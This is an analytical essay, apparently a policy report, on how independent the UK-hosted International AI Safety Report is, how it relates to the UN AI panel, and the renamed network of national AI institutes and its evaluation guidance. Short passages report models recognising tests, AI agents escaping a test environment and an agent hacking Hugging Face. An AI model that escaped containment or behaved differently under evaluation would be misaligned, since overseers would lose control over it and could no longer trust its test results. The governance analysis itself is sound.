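Ministers in the countries that hosted later summits have supported the Report. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, said before the Paris summit that the work must continue "in the long term in the general interest". In his foreword to the second edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, singled out the Report's treatment of "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take a particular precaution if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties from the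 New Delhi summit, but thought such meetings helped governments to coordinate informally.

That may be right, but informal coordination leaves little evidence, and a minister's foreword shows only that the minister was willing to be associated with the Report. France and India each welcomed the Report and then ran a summit on much broader themes. The Report may have had more effect on what officials said to one another in private, but finding out would require interviewing them.

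At least one of the report's ideas has appeared elsewhere. The second edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. In July 2026 the UN Scientific Panel reached a very similar conclusion, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But Bengio also co-chairs that panel and may have brought the idea with him.

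### A third edition

In January 2025, the British government promised to keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and said the participating countries had agreed to this. It expected talks at the UN, in the network of AI institutes and elsewhere to help settle where the Report should go. Bengio was to remain Chair for 2025, and he also chaired the 2026 edition.

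Britain holds the Report as a steward for others and expects to hand it over, but its promise to do so sets no deadline and names no body that must choose the new home. Britain therefore stays in charge by default until the other governments agree on one. That may suit everyone, since the other governments get the Report without having to pay for a new office. The British government has since changed its prime minister and abolished DSIT, the ministry that was carrying out the promise. The commitment was made in the government's name and should outlast DSIT, though the new prime minister could easily reconsider it.

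The next summit, in Geneva, is the obvious occasion for a third edition. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027. The hosts have chosen two priorities, AI as a source of prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", and the second would give them a reason to want the Report. It is unclear whether a third edition will be ready in time. The second took about six months to plan and another six or seven to write and review. At the same pace, planning for a Geneva edition would have to be under way by the middle of 2026, and writing would have to start by about the end of the year.

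## How independent the Report is of the British government

Britain commissioned the Report, supplies most of the secretariat and owns the copyright. When the first full edition came out in January 2025, the UK government still claimed there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Taken literally, that can't be right. The same announcement describes a review to which technology companies contributed, and nominees from 30 governments could also comment on drafts. There would be no reason to collect comments that couldn't change the text.

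It is easier to test the narrower claim that no government, including the British one, can put something into the Report or keep something out against the wishes of the scientists responsible for it. This depends on more than who edits the text, because ministers who never see a draft could still replace the chair, reassign the staff or cut off the funding. It therefore helps to separate editorial independence from independence in appointments, operations, finance and law.

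### Five kinds of independence

The Report's editorial independence means that its scientists decide the text. Under the rules of February 2024, the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, has "final decision-making authority" over the Report's scope, its writers and its content, "including wording in the final version". The UK government published these rules, which give it no veto. Its nominee on the advisory panel has the same rights as the other nominees and can ask for a footnote if Bengio overrules him.

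In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the arrangement differently, writing that "the independent writing team jointly had full discretion over its content" under the Chair's leadership. In a summary on Bengio's website, they extend this discretion to all of the more than 100 contributing experts. The edition's introduction counts the government-nominated panel as part of the writing team, which would give officials a share in the final say. A few pages earlier, however, they describe a writing team of just over 30 members and a panel that only gives feedback. This is probably careless drafting, but it matters who answers for a disputed sentence. Both the rules and the edition's disclaimer give ultimate responsibility to Bengio.

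An exception in the rules may matter more than these discrepancies. Under the rules, the process should be public, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". An exception of this kind is reasonable, because governments hold sensitive information about weapons and unreleased models. But the rules don't specify which government may invoke it or who checks that the secrecy is justified.

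The British government picked Bengio as Chair, and he picked everyone who writes the Report. Bengio's *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* describes the mandate as international, following from a resolution by 30 countries at Bletchley. Those countries accepted him as Chair and nominated the panel that advises him, but the rules don't cover his dismissal, his replacement or the length of his term.

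In practice, Bengio's position is probably stronger than this suggests. He has posts at the Université de Montréal, Mila and LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, so he doesn't depend on Britain for his income. If ministers dismissed a Turing Award winner over an unwelcome finding, they would also draw far more attention to the finding. A less eminent successor would lack this protection and would have to rely on rules that don't yet exist.

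The Report is least independent in its day-to-day operation. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition, lists the staff as a "UK Government Secretariat", with one colleague from Mila. By 2026, five of the fourteen named staff were from Mila, and AISI employed the rest. AISI's web page on the interim report, which has the same title, describes the report as "coordinated by AISI".

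AISI's staff sort and summarise the advisory panel's comments, so they could make a serious objection look minor without changing the draft. There's no sign that they have, but the rules don't make them answerable to Bengio, rather than to their managers, on questions of content. The United Nations has been more careful with its own scientific panel on AI. According to its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the three people who helped with editing and drafting reported to the panel on the substance of the text.

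The British ministry, DSIT, also had someone on the Report's advisory panel. In July 2025 the UK government listed its nominee as Chris Johnson, DSIT's chief scientific adviser. About half of the 31 nominees named on that list worked for their governments or advised them, but only Johnson had colleagues from his own ministry running the review.

The published rules don't mention funding. An ordinary budget decision could break Britain's promise to keep the secretariat going, though Mila's staff might then continue part of the work. Cutting the funding would be a more effective way to end the series than to change the text of a report, unless the people working on the Report began to anticipate what the government wanted.

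In law, the Report looks like a government document, with Crown copyright, an enquiries address at DSIT and a ministry report number, DSIT 2026/001. Outsiders have sometimes taken it for one. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) describes it as a "U.K. government report". On its website, the UK government filed the interim edition under "Research and analysis" and the full edition under "Independent report".

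Britain's legal ties to the Report are the most visible but probably the least important. Crown copyright gives ministers very little power over the text, because the open licence lets anyone copy and adapt it. Ministers could publish a version without the awkward passages, but so could anyone else. The United Nations, by contrast, reserves all rights in its own panel's report and forbids commercial reproduction without permission.

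### What would count as interference

Interference would mean bypassing Bengio's judgment as Chair or putting improper pressure on him. For example, a minister might threaten to withdraw staff unless a finding was removed, or block the appointment of a particular writer. The secretariat might fail to pass on another government's objection, or hold back a finished edition until after an awkward decision. A nominee may harshly criticise a draft without interfering, since the rules invite comments, and a member of the secretariat may likewise tell Bengio that a paragraph is too technical for ministers.

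There is no known case of the British government doing any of these things. This is some reassurance, particularly about crude interference, because most of the writers work at universities and research institutes outside Britain's control, and some of them would probably have objected publicly to a minister's order.

Quieter pressure would be harder to detect, because the evidence would be in drafts, comments and emails. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see what happened to an objection. The rules for the AI Report don't require this, though it would be an inexpensive way to support the claim of full discretion. Even a complete set of comments wouldn't reveal that a writer had avoided a subject because he guessed the host would dislike it.

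### The narrowing to "emerging risks"

The change of scope in 2026 is the most natural reason for that kind of suspicion. Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition to the "emerging risks" of frontier AI. They acknowledge in a footnote that this left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered.

The timing could be taken as evidence that AISI's staff were steering the Report. Peter Kyle announced in February 2025 that AISI would not focus on bias. Planning for the Report's second edition began that same month, and when the edition appeared, bias was no longer one of its subjects.

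In his foreword, Bengio says he narrowed the Report because careful analysis is especially useful at the frontier of AI, where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower Report would complement the UN's scientific panel, which deals with AI's wider effects. He says he made the change after "extensive consultation" but doesn't say whom he consulted. He and his colleagues also appeal to the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories paid particular attention to the frontier, though they mentioned fairness and privacy too.

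The argument about the UN panel is reasonable, but the dates do not fit it well. Governments had committed to a panel in September 2024, so Bengio's team could expect one. The General Assembly established it only on 26 August 2025, after planning for the second edition had finished, and appointed its members in February 2026. The document that the narrower Report was meant to complement did not exist until about five months after the Report was published.

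The argument from uncertainty explains only some of the topics that stayed in the Report. Bengio and his colleagues describe the evidence on harms from AI-generated media as robust, yet they kept the subject. They also kept jobs and human autonomy, which have little to do with security and would have been obvious topics to cut if AISI had been imposing its own remit.

Most likely, Bengio chose the scope because he wanted it. He had been warning about the dangers of advanced AI for years and didn't need British officials to interest him in them. But the rules let him alone make the decision, Britain had selected him, and his priorities were close to Britain's. Britain may therefore get the Report it wants without interfering.

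### The missing American nominee

The advisory panel's list in July 2025 includes Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. The list in the 2026 edition leaves out the United States but otherwise has the same countries and organisations. Bengio has said that the Americans commented on earlier versions of the second edition but declined to put their name to the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a reporter asked why.

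The United States may have objected to the Report's content, or it may simply have been pulling out of international bodies. It left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, just before the edition came out. Vice-President Vance had also said at the Paris summit that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). But the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration later in February, so it wasn't rejecting every international text on AI. This makes an objection to this particular Report somewhat more likely, although a broad, nonbinding declaration was also easier to accept.

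The episode is a mildly encouraging sign that Britain does not control the Report. British ministers had good reasons to keep Washington happy and the Report's membership complete, but if they were shaping the text for that purpose, they failed. The writers may have softened some passages without satisfying the Americans, but nobody has produced evidence of it.

Under the rules, the Americans could have stayed and recorded their disagreement in a footnote. They left instead, and so gave up the right to comment on future drafts as a government. Their departure mainly hurt the Report's standing, since American academics still wrote parts of it and the big American developers still reviewed it.

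### Two ministers' forewords

The second edition opens with a foreword by Bengio, followed by forewords from the British and Indian ministers, Kanishka Narayan and Ashwini Vaishnaw. Narayan writes that he is "delighted to present this Report". It would have been better to leave presenting it to the Chair, because the Report is meant to be independent of governments.

Both ministers use their forewords to present their own policies. Narayan connects shared understanding with trust, adoption and prosperity, as his government generally did when presenting AI at the time, and mentions AISI as an institution that Britain supports. Vaishnaw calls for fair access to computing power and data. Bengio's team recommends no policies, but readers see two politicians' preferences before the executive summary.

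This is a problem of presentation, and there's little reason to think it affected the findings. The forewords are signed, so readers can tell them apart from the writers' text. In his foreword, Vaishnaw lists concentration of power, jobs and human autonomy among the challenges that the Report reviews, but the table of contents has sections only on the last two. The British and Indian governments might have caught this mismatch if they had been supervising the text closely.

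Secretary-General António Guterres handled the same problem more tactfully in July 2026, at the United Nations briefing on its panel's first report. He urged governments not to wait, then left the room "in full respect for the panel's independence" so that the co-chairs could present the findings themselves.

### AISI's own research

The Report assesses test results like those AISI publishes, while AISI's staff organise the Report's review. AISI has also commented on a draft directly. In the 2024 interim edition, the secretariat thanked AISI and four other British organisations for their feedback. The 2026 edition doesn't list AISI among its reviewing organisations, but its informal reviewers include Kobi Hackenburg, who has studied political persuasion at AISI.

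Counting AISI's papers in the reference list would roughly measure how much the Report relies on the institute, but a high count would not necessarily mean the Report lacks independence. Few outside bodies have had AISI's access to unreleased models, so anyone reviewing tests of those models has to cite it often. The UN panel, which has no British secretariat, also cites Hackenburg's work on persuasion.

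It would be more worrying if the Report relied too readily on AISI's results or left out criticism of its methods. On the most important point it does neither, since it finds that testing before release has become less reliable, even though AISI's reputation rests largely on such tests.

The Report already puts an asterisk in its references beside work that comes from AI companies, such as Anthropic's and DeepSeek's papers on their own models. A second mark for work by AISI would show readers where the Report depends on its host.

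### How the climate panel and the United Nations do it

Britain alone commissions the Report and leaves the work to independent scientists, which is unusual for an international assessment. The rules borrow from the IPCC's practice but omit its best-known feature, government approval of the summary.

Climate scientists write the chapters of an IPCC report, and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. They work by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence until everyone accepts the wording. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing.

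Government approval gives the IPCC's findings political weight, because a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as the work of activists. It also guards against control by a single host, since nearly two hundred governments are watching one another. But approval causes delay and risks diluting the findings. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years and adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. An AI report on that timetable would be useless for most practical purposes. Under the IPCC's procedure, the United States could also have stayed in the process in early 2026 and held up the AI Report's summary.

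No government approves what the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes, although the General Assembly established the panel by consensus. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, taking account of governments' nominations, and the General Assembly appointed them. No country may have more than two members. Britain has one, Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of digital technology.

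Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must promise not to take instructions from any government. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs in March 2026. Two members are American, but they don't represent the US government, so it can't withdraw them the way it withdrew from the advisory panel.

Governments disagreed about how independent of them the UN's scientific panel on AI should be. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that those countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a bigger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise, in which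 an advisory council could amend the text and approve the report by a two-thirds majority. This would have prevented any single member from vetoing the report, but allowed the council to outvote scientists on a question of fact.

Bengio defended the UN's choice at the launch. He told reporters that what is true is a different question from what people want, and that the truth suffers when the two are mixed. He cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as an example. He may be right about the danger, but governments also gain a stake in the result when they approve it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had argued for a UN process with deep involvement from member states because such a process would give scientific conclusions political legitimacy.

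The UN panel's independence from governments doesn't free it from other pressures. By Oweke's count, four of its members work mainly for big American technology companies, whereas none of the 33 writers of the 2026 Report lists a leading AI developer as an employer. The panel's money came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body. Having four donors makes the panel less dependent on any one, but all gave voluntarily and could stop. The General Assembly left the panel to write its own rules of procedure because governments could not agree on detailed ones.

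The panel also has to find wording that 40 people can accept. Ressa called the preliminary report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", since members had to negotiate hardest over the most contested findings. In Bengio's Report, by contrast, the Chair can settle a disagreement and publish text that several nominees dislike. The Report can therefore be blunter, but readers have to trust Bengio's judgment, and other countries have to trust Britain not to abuse its position as host.

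Moving the Report to a permanent home at the UN would make it less dependent on the British government but also less free to be blunt. A less drastic reform would be to leave it where it is but give the Chair a fixed term, make the secretariat answer to him on content, and publish the reviewers' comments. The British government could make these changes without giving up the work or slowing the Report down much.

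### How the Report and the UN panel divide the field

The UN panel has a much wider scope than the Report. The panel covers AI's opportunities and effects as well as its risks, but it must leave out military uses. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, has findings on health and education, the economy, the environment, human rights, culture and child safety.

The difference is clearest on inequality between countries. The UN's experts report that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. They argue that most other countries depend on systems they can't build or inspect, and that giving people access to AI tools isn't enough if their country lacks the data, skills and institutions to use them well. A delegate from a poor country would probably find that discussion more immediately useful than a chapter on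 how models behave during tests.

The two overlap on the dangers of advanced systems. Both warn that AI agents are improving quickly and that models can recognise tests, and both describe the evidence dilemma. A minister who read the same warning in each might think two groups had reached it independently.

The Report and the UN panel have several people in common besides Bengio. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, senior advisers to the Report in 2026, are members of the UN panel, as is Balaraman Ravindran, whom India had nominated to the Report's advisory panel. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the Report in 2025. These links help the two bodies avoid duplication, but they also make agreement between them weaker confirmation than it looks, especially where it reflects Bengio's own views.

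For now, the UN panel can't fully take over the subjects that the Report dropped. Its members wrote their first text in about a month and a half and covered seven broad areas in fewer than 60 pages, including hundreds of references. In its *FAQ*, the UN nevertheless presents the panel as the first global scientific body on AI, filling a gap that no existing body addresses. That description is fair if "global" means that every UN member had a say in creating the panel. But by July 2026, Bengio's other team had published two much longer editions with advice from nominees of about 30 countries.

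The Report and the UN panel's annual report may soon compete for the same readers. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page lists the panel's next annual report for May 2027 in New York, and the Geneva AI summit follows in June. If Bengio's team produces a third edition for Geneva, governments will receive two long scientific assessments of AI within weeks of each other, with Bengio at the head of both.

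### Criticism of the Report's framing

Some critics think that a report about the dangers of frontier AI starts from a wrong premise. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, dismisses the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Vance complained similarly, in his remark about hand-wringing, that worrying about safety means losing the benefits. A report could mislead readers by covering the risks in detail and the benefits in a paragraph, even if every sentence in it were accurate.

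The second edition is more restrained than this criticism suggests. Bengio and his colleagues wrote that current systems weren't capable enough to escape human control permanently, that AI had so far not affected overall employment, and that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI in cybersecurity. The writers included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. The charge of alarmism has also become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, though OpenAI contained them.

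Other critics worry instead that a focus on frontier AI distracts governments from the harm AI does now. Many participants had made a similar point at Bletchley, and the change of scope in 2026 gave critics a new reason to make it. Bengio's justification for the change is a good argument for having two reports, but it would be stronger if the UN panel had already matched the Report's depth.

Oweke points out that industry pays for much of AI research in general, and has less interest in studying AI's effects on society than in developing products. No choice of scope would solve this problem, because scientists who review the existing literature, as both groups do, will inherit its gaps. The Carnegie Endowment paper notes that insisting on peer-reviewed work also excludes the newest information, much of which companies keep to themselves. Even Bengio's writers, who are free to use work without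 peer review, can't cite what the companies haven't published.

The Carnegie Endowment concluded in 2024 that no single effort could be fast, inclusive and rigorous at once, and recommended several complementary ones. It credited the Report, which it called "UK-led", with accomplishing a great deal in a short time. On that view, Britain's close involvement was one of the compromises needed to get a report quickly, and other bodies could make up for what the Report lacked in inclusiveness.

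Another complaint is that describing dangers without recommending anything achieves too little. At the UN launch, a reporter from the news agency AFP said that climate scientists had spent decades explaining the problem and that "it didn't work". Bengio replied that the UN had created a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments could argue about policy with the panel's findings in front of them. The General Assembly set up the panel and the forum in the same resolution, and the panel must present its report at the forum every year. The Report that Britain hosts makes no recommendations either, but it has no forum of its own. Since Seoul it has depended on the hosts of the AI summits, who choose their own themes and don't have to give it a place on the programme.

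## Coordinating the network of national AI institutes

Since November 2024, government institutes that test AI models in nine countries and the European Union have belonged to a network where they compare methods, test some models together and write guidance. The United States chaired it first. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, Britain took over the leading role with a new title, Network Coordinator, and the members removed the word "safety" from the Network's name.

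### From Seoul to San Francisco

The idea became official at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, when ten countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and referred to the agreement on testing that a smaller group had reached on the second day at Bletchley. They also listed optional joint activities for their institutes, such as sharing information about models' risks, monitoring safety incidents and building tests.

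Both Britain and the United States could claim to have started the Network. At Seoul, the UK government announced a network of public bodies "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute", which was the first of its kind. But according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched it at Seoul. In September, she and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed that Kenya would be a member. Germany and Italy had signed at Seoul but did not become members in their own right.

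The members first met in San Francisco that November. The American institute, part of the US standards agency NIST, was "inaugural chair", according to NIST's fact sheet for the meeting, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. In a joint mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion, which meant helping countries in all regions to take part. The promise on each priority includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

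Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated images, audio and text. Much of this was for the donors' own programmes, so the pledges didn't give the Network a budget. South Korea's contribution, for example, went through its own institute.

The members still had to discuss how to govern themselves. Just before the meeting, CSIS had pointed out that the Seoul text contained no rules on leadership or voting, so by default the members would either act by consensus or opt in to particular projects. It recommended giving more say to members who contributed more. This would have favoured Britain, whose institute had about £50 million a year when most others had around $10 million. But CSIS, whose paper Microsoft supported, wanted the United States to earn leadership, because any shared safety practices would mainly affect American companies.

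### From an American chair to a British coordinator

Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US institute and chaired the Network, resigned after Donald Trump took office. Her departure left the Network without a chair, although the United States remained the chair country. THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair* reports that the directors discussed the vacancy at the Paris summit, where Ilott expressed an interest. They elected him at their July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, and he was to start in November.

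By then both Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*, reported speculation about what this meant for the Network. In Vancouver the two governments proposed renaming the Network too. According to THE AI, the Americans wanted to replace "safety" with "standards" and the British wanted "security", but Japan, Singapore and South Korea objected, and the members put off the decision until December.

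Kim Myung-joo, the head of the South Korean institute, gave a similar account to the news service MLex. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) cites no vote but reports that opposition from some members was enough to stop the proposal for a new name, which both the outgoing and incoming leaders had wanted.

The members met again in December in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. This time they agreed on a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes neither "standards" nor "security". According to a draft document cited in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025), the change was due to a "re-focus" of the group's priorities.

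Britain became coordinator rather than chair, and the announcements do not explain why. The members may have wanted a less grand title, or the Trump administration may have disliked the idea of a foreign chair, but both are guesses. The members had elected Ilott by name in July, but in December the role went to the United Kingdom, when AISI had only an interim director.

### What the coordinator can and cannot do

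The coordinator's clearest task is to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance. UK AISI said it would lead this work "in the UK's role as Network Coordinator in 2026" in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026. Ministers had said more vaguely, in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, that Britain would be "helping shape" rigorous methods of measurement. Neither text gives the coordinator its own budget or vote, or says what happens after 2026.

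Britain does not have to host the meetings. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the one in San Diego. The members usually meet alongside a big research conference, which makes it easier to include academics and companies. AISI publishes accounts of the discussions, but it has not promised to pay for other members' travel, research or testing.

Britain's role as coordinator has elements of both a chair, which normally presides over meetings and speaks for the group, and a secretariat, which does the staff work and takes instructions from the members. Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain would "lead from the front", which sounds like a chair's role, but drafting a document that ten members can accept is mostly secretariat work. The International AI Safety Report's secretariat works under published rules and has a Chair to advise. The coordinator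 has no comparable public rules, so outsiders can't tell, for instance, who settles a dispute over a draft.

The coordinator can't order an institute to take part in a project or follow the guidance. The country leading the Network also lacked the power to change the Network's name in Vancouver. This weakness partly makes up for the missing rules, because if Britain used the role to promote its own preferences, the other members could withhold their agreement, as three did in July 2025. They would find it harder to deal with a coordinator that did too little, since none has a stated right to take over the work.

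### The points of consensus

In February 2026 the members published eight points on which they agreed and five questions on which they did not. According to the UK AISI version of the list, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it and tailor its conditions to that purpose. They should explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, check the quality of the results and state how uncertain they are. They should also report each evaluation separately, with headline findings that a non-specialist can understand.

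Safeguards may work differently depending on the language and culture in which people use a system. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might not refuse it in another language. The members had emphasised linguistic diversity in their mission statement, and this part of their original purpose clearly outlasted the renaming.

The open questions were more practical. Members had not settled how far evaluators should base their tests on a "risk model", an account of how an ability could lead to real harm. They were also unsure what to prioritise when money is short, what to keep secret, how flexible a reporting template should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with the bank's data, instructions and filters, any of which could cause a failure.

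Other members took on several of these questions. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to start with the decision their results would inform, and to run light tests before expensive ones. Canada's argued for openness about methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) took up a discussion the directors had begun in San Diego. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian contribution, lists the safety unit of the EU's AI Office among the contributors to the series. The other members' willingness to do this work themselves, with Britain coordinating, is better evidence of a functioning network than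 a document drafted in London would be.

### What the guidance asks of evaluators

The members completed their first guidance document in July 2026, when they met in Seoul alongside another research conference. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), credited to the Network under its new initials, is meant for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers.

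Evaluators should first define what they want to measure. "Scientific ability" is too vague, but they can test the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They then look for an existing set of questions and check that it is neither too easy nor too hard to separate the models. They should also consider whether the questions have leaked into a model's training data, since a model may score well on questions it has seen without being able to solve new ones.

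The most detailed advice concerns capability elicitation, which means adjusting the instructions and settings so that a model shows what it can do. A badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak. But an evaluator who keeps rewriting the prompt until the score improves may end up with a prompt that works only for those questions.

To prevent this, NAAIMES recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for experiments and 150 for tuning, and keep the other 46 for the final test. Nobody should look at those 46 until the tuning is finished.

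This protects the result from over-tuning but makes it less precise. If a model answers half of the 46 questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. With all 200 questions, it would be about 7. The percentages are only a rule of thumb. An evaluator with thousands of questions would not need to use so many for tuning, so the trade-off is harder for small evaluators with short tests.

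Evaluators must also report how many attempts the model had. One common score, pass@k, counts a question as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five attempts. The model could therefore look poor or excellent depending on the scoring rule. Both figures are correct, but someone who will use the model only once needs the 30% figure.

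Before relying on an automatic marker, evaluators should compare its decisions with human judgments on a sample of answers. They should do small trial runs, keep full logs, and record the model version, its settings and whether its safeguards were on. They should also read some transcripts, since a model may have found the answers online or behaved differently because it recognised the test. If a model mentions that it is being tested, evaluators should report this, but a model that doesn't mention it may still have noticed.

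A company that already tests models well will learn little from most of this, but a new evaluator in a country without much expertise could learn a lot. Two organisations that follow the same procedure should also find it easier to compare their results. There is some demand for such help. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that participants in that summer's meetings generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the government institutes.

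The guidance does not explain how to build a new test or how to interpret the results. It excludes deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards, which are a large part of AISI's work, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It also leaves out most of the problems specific to testing AI agents, the kind of system that hacked Hugging Face that same month. The members covered automated tests first because new evaluators were likely to start there, and they plan to cover agents next. That order is reasonable for teaching people to test models, but it puts the easier cases before the more dangerous ones.

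Some members have begun to distribute the guidance. On 24 July 2026, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a summary, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, which credited the country's own institute with contributing to the guidance. It is too early to know whether evaluators will change what they do.

### The American draft behind it

The guidance draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, an American document on the same subject. NIST announced the first public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network published its points of consensus, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

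The Network's guidance follows the first two parts and leaves out most of the third. It takes its three principles of test design from the American draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. It refers readers to the draft about ten times, often for more detail. It has no section on reporting, which is odd because several of the points agreed in February were about how to report results. Presumably the members thought the American text covered this well enough, or they could not agree on a template.

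NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) claims that the February consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts". The later guidance supports this, but it also draws on British and Singaporean work. Its division of questions into three sets comes from AISI, several passages refer readers to a Singaporean guide for testing applications, and the software it recommends is British and Singaporean. Britain led the drafting, but the Americans supplied much of the framework, so coordinating the Network did not give Britain control of the Network's ideas.

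This arrangement could work well for everyone, since American developers are more likely to accept methods that resemble their own government's. But other members may find it awkward to depend on a draft that NIST can revise without asking them.

### Two readings of the new name

On one reading, the members gave up the Network's purpose when they dropped "safety" from its name. They had founded it to advance AI safety and to help governments understand and reduce the risks of advanced systems. The British announcement of December 2025 covers trust, adoption, jobs and business opportunities. It doesn't mention risk, and the word "safety" appears only in the Network's old name.

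Rachovitsa, the human rights lawyer who accuses Britain of turning towards American priorities, comes closest to being a named advocate of this view. She published her criticism three weeks before the announcement of the Network's new name, so she was not responding to it. But she had described the Network's mission as advancing the science of AI safety, and her argument about AISI applies to the Network at least as well. Japan, Singapore and South Korea had also defended the old name in July, though the reports do not explain why they accepted a different one in December.

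The other reading is that the members gave up the word "safety" to keep the United States in the Network and the technical work going. Washington disliked the word. In May 2026 NIST also removed it from the name of its consortium of companies and universities, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported. The United States stayed in the renamed Network, hosted the San Diego meeting and contributed heavily to the guidance. That same winter it declined to put its name to the International AI Safety Report, which kept "safety" in its title.

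NIST says CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That supports the second reading, although NIST doesn't say the United States would have left if the name had stayed the same. Kim had made the same practical case for compromise in July, arguing that differences between governments should not stop the institutes from working together. But his institute opposed the new names proposed at the time, so he can't be counted as an advocate of dropping "safety".

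The second reading explains the technical work better, but it is too favourable to Britain. The United States had remained a member under the old name for most of 2025, so the name alone had not made it leave. Britain had also asked to drop "safety" to match the new name of its own institute, so it was not simply making a concession to an ally.

The talk of trust and adoption was not new either. In 2024 Kelly told CSIS that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". Her successors kept the argument about trust, adoption and innovation but dropped safety from it. The purpose has become narrower, but under the guidance evaluators should still look for cheating and for models that recognise tests, and the risk of cyber misuse is listed as a possible subject for an evaluation. Good measurement is as useful to a company that only wants to know which model to buy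 as it is for safety, and the new name does not indicate which of these comes first.

### Ten members, without China or India

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. This list has not changed since 2024. Kenya was the only member not listed among those attending the Vancouver meeting (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

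China has never been a member of the Network. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called it "notable by its absence" in 2024, since it had attended Bletchley. But China was not in the smaller Bletchley group on testing that the Network grew out of, so Britain did not lose China as a member while coordinating. Britain would struggle to bring China in now, because the members work largely by consensus and one of them takes part to counter authoritarian influence.

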